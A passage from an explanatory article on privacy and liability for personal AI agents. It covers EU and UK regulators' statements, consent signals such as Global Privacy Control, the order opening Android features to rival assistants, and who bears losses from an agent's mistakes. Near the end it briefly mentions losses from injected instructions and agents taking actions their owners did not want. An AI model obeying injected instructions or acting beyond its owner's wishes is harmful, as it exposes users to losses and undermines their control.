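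Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the large technology companies for the whole EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, published on 4 December 2026, warns that people who write to an agent's user probably do not know the agent exists. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages extracted by their agents or similar tools, but committed not to after the regulator objected. The Commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR and a serious intrusion on both users and non-users.

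That commitment covers training and doesn't stop an agent from reading the messages to answer them. People in Ilse's chats can ask a company to delete their data or object to its use, but first they have to know which company has it. Ilse can help by telling them that an assistant handles her mail and keeping the assistant out of conversations where someone would mind.

A user who withdraws permission can't use the law to retrieve all the data already shared, and earlier lawful use remains lawful. A company that relied only on her consent generally has to delete the data if she asks. It also has to notify the companies it passed the data to, unless doing so is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A private buyer who has her home address doesn't have these duties.

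#### What else regulators did in 2026

The Irish regulator's earlier review of AI products covered agent launches by five companies. It found that it was still unclear how the agents process personal data and affect users' rights, according to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. In November, data protection authorities from around the world adopted a resolution on agents at the Global Privacy Assembly in Brussels. The resolution stresses existing data protection duties and human oversight, but the official summaries announce no new deadlines or changes to Italian law, according to LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana*.

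Consumer regulators have mostly offered advice so far. The ICO and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority recommend starting with the most limited mode, connecting only the accounts the agent needs, and checking whether a permission is for one task or ongoing. The advice is sensible, but owners can follow it only if the product has those settings. Malcolm writes that the ICO will act against companies that rush products out without meaningful user controls, and that it will publish guidance in spring 2027.

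### Choices that a machine can read

Ilse might prefer to set a privacy choice once and have every website receive it automatically. Some browsers tried this more than 15 years ago with a signal called Do Not Track, but advertisers ignored it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making such signals binding as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*, websites and apps would have to accept consent or refusal in a machine-readable form, and browser makers would have to let users send it. Maruccia's *Europe wants to kill the cookie pop-ups they created* adds that websites would have to honour a choice for at least six months. After a refusal, a site therefore could not keep asking until the visitor gave in.

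The German news report *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* describes how people could also have set their preferences in the operating system or through specialised "consent agents". A personal assistant might have become such an agent. News media would have been exempt to protect their advertising income.

The proposal is not law, and its prospects have worsened. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position that removes the browser-based system, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). They would instead reduce cookie banners by allowing more uses without consent. Kollnig (2026), in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe’s Cookie Banner Problem*, attributes their opposition to fears, encouraged by Google, about advertising revenue. Kollnig has worked on the technology and favours it.

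The European Parliament could still try to restore the system. Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera* reports that its members proposed 1,840 amendments to the package and that the lead negotiators want committees to vote before February 2027. Negotiations with the member states can begin only once Parliament has a position.

California is further ahead. A browser signal called Global Privacy Control lets users opt out of websites selling their data or sharing it with unfamiliar third parties. Kollnig writes that twelve US states now legally require companies to honour it, and that online advertising hasn't collapsed as a result. He adds that a Californian law passed in October 2025 will require every browser to offer an opt-out signal by January 2027.

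Global Privacy Control has succeeded where Do Not Track failed, largely because the law requires recipients to comply. But it expresses only one narrow refusal, so Ilse can't use it to say that a florist may have her phone number for a delivery. It also doesn't limit what her own agent sends. An agent that browses for her should at least send the same signal as her usual browser, or she could lose the protection when she delegates an errand.

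### Rival assistants and access to the phone

Ilse can withdraw permission from one assistant more easily if another can replace it. Many of the Android functions a replacement would need are currently reserved for Google's Gemini. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to competing AI services under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists the features, which include AppFunctions, screen automation, and continuous data from the microphone, camera and screen. Google must make the changes in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest.

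Access will still depend on the user's consent, and Google may require certification for five of the features, including AppFunctions and screen automation. Independent bodies will also be able to certify assistants. According to The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026), Google can't revoke a certification that one of these bodies has given an assistant, but it can revoke the body's own approval. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that the certification scheme gives Google back some of the discretion that the draft measures had taken away.

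Continuous sensor data falls outside the certification scheme, so any assistant the owner installs may request it. Rivals must also get the same consent conditions as Google's own services, and The Hacker News describes those conditions as lighter than the separate approval that other apps need for each use. Equal treatment could mean that every assistant can use the microphone after a single tap. Google could presumably also treat rivals equally by strengthening the prompts for every assistant, including Gemini, as long as it doesn't add unnecessary obstacles.

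Google has appealed the European Commission's decision to the EU's General Court, but an appeal doesn't by itself suspend the decision. In Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*, Google's competition director argues that the decision would weaken "vital security protections on Android". The Commission replies in its published answers that privacy and security laws continue to apply and that users decide which assistants get access.

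Apple has kept its new assistant, Siri AI, off iPhones and iPads in the EU, although it has been available on Macs there since September, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*. Apple claims that the law would force it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access" to a device, MacRumors reports in *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026). The Commission says that Apple failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and asked for a blanket exemption instead.

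None of the 11 Android features gives assistants a shared place to store the owner's rules. If Ilse switched assistants, she might have to answer her four questions again, and withdrawing permission from the new assistant wouldn't affect the old one. A single set of rules in the operating system would let her change both assistants' permissions at once.

### Who answers for a permitted mistake

Suppose Ilse's agent follows her rules but still orders the wrong bandages. Google's draft notice for Gemini's screen automation would have made her responsible. Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* quotes the notice from a test version of the Google app: "You’re responsible for what it does on your behalf, so supervise it closely." The final wording may differ. Android Authority points out that close supervision seems to defeat the purpose of a feature meant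 to do routine tasks with little human involvement.

Holding the owner responsible has some merit. Ilse chose the limits, she benefits from the agent's work, and the shop that filled the order did nothing wrong. If the company had to pay for every purchase a customer regretted, it would probably block many useful purchases.

The company chooses the model, the default settings and the wording of the prompts, and an owner can't inspect the code behind them. Approval is also weak evidence that someone accepted a risk, because in Yan's experiment people with standing rules approved most of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

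A fairer division of the loss would depend on where the mistake arose, which the record can help to establish. If the prompt showed the right product and price and Ilse approved it, she should usually bear the loss. If the software mislabelled the order or failed to apply her limit, the agent's company should pay. If a tool's description was false, its developer should bear at least part of the loss. Losses from injected instructions are harder to allocate, because the attacker is to blame but is rarely available to pay, and the agent's company is better placed than Ilse to prevent the attack.

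The law doesn't follow this division neatly, but an on-screen notice can't settle the matter alone. EU consumer law can invalidate unfair contract terms. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't let manufacturers exclude their liability by contract. It covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. Ilse might therefore get compensation under the directive if a defective agent erased her family photos, but not if it erased her patient records or bought the wrong bandages. For the bandages, she would have to rely on her contract with the agent's company, the shop's returns policy, or, if they weren't for her physiotherapy practice, the right EU law gives consumers to cancel most online purchases within 14 days.
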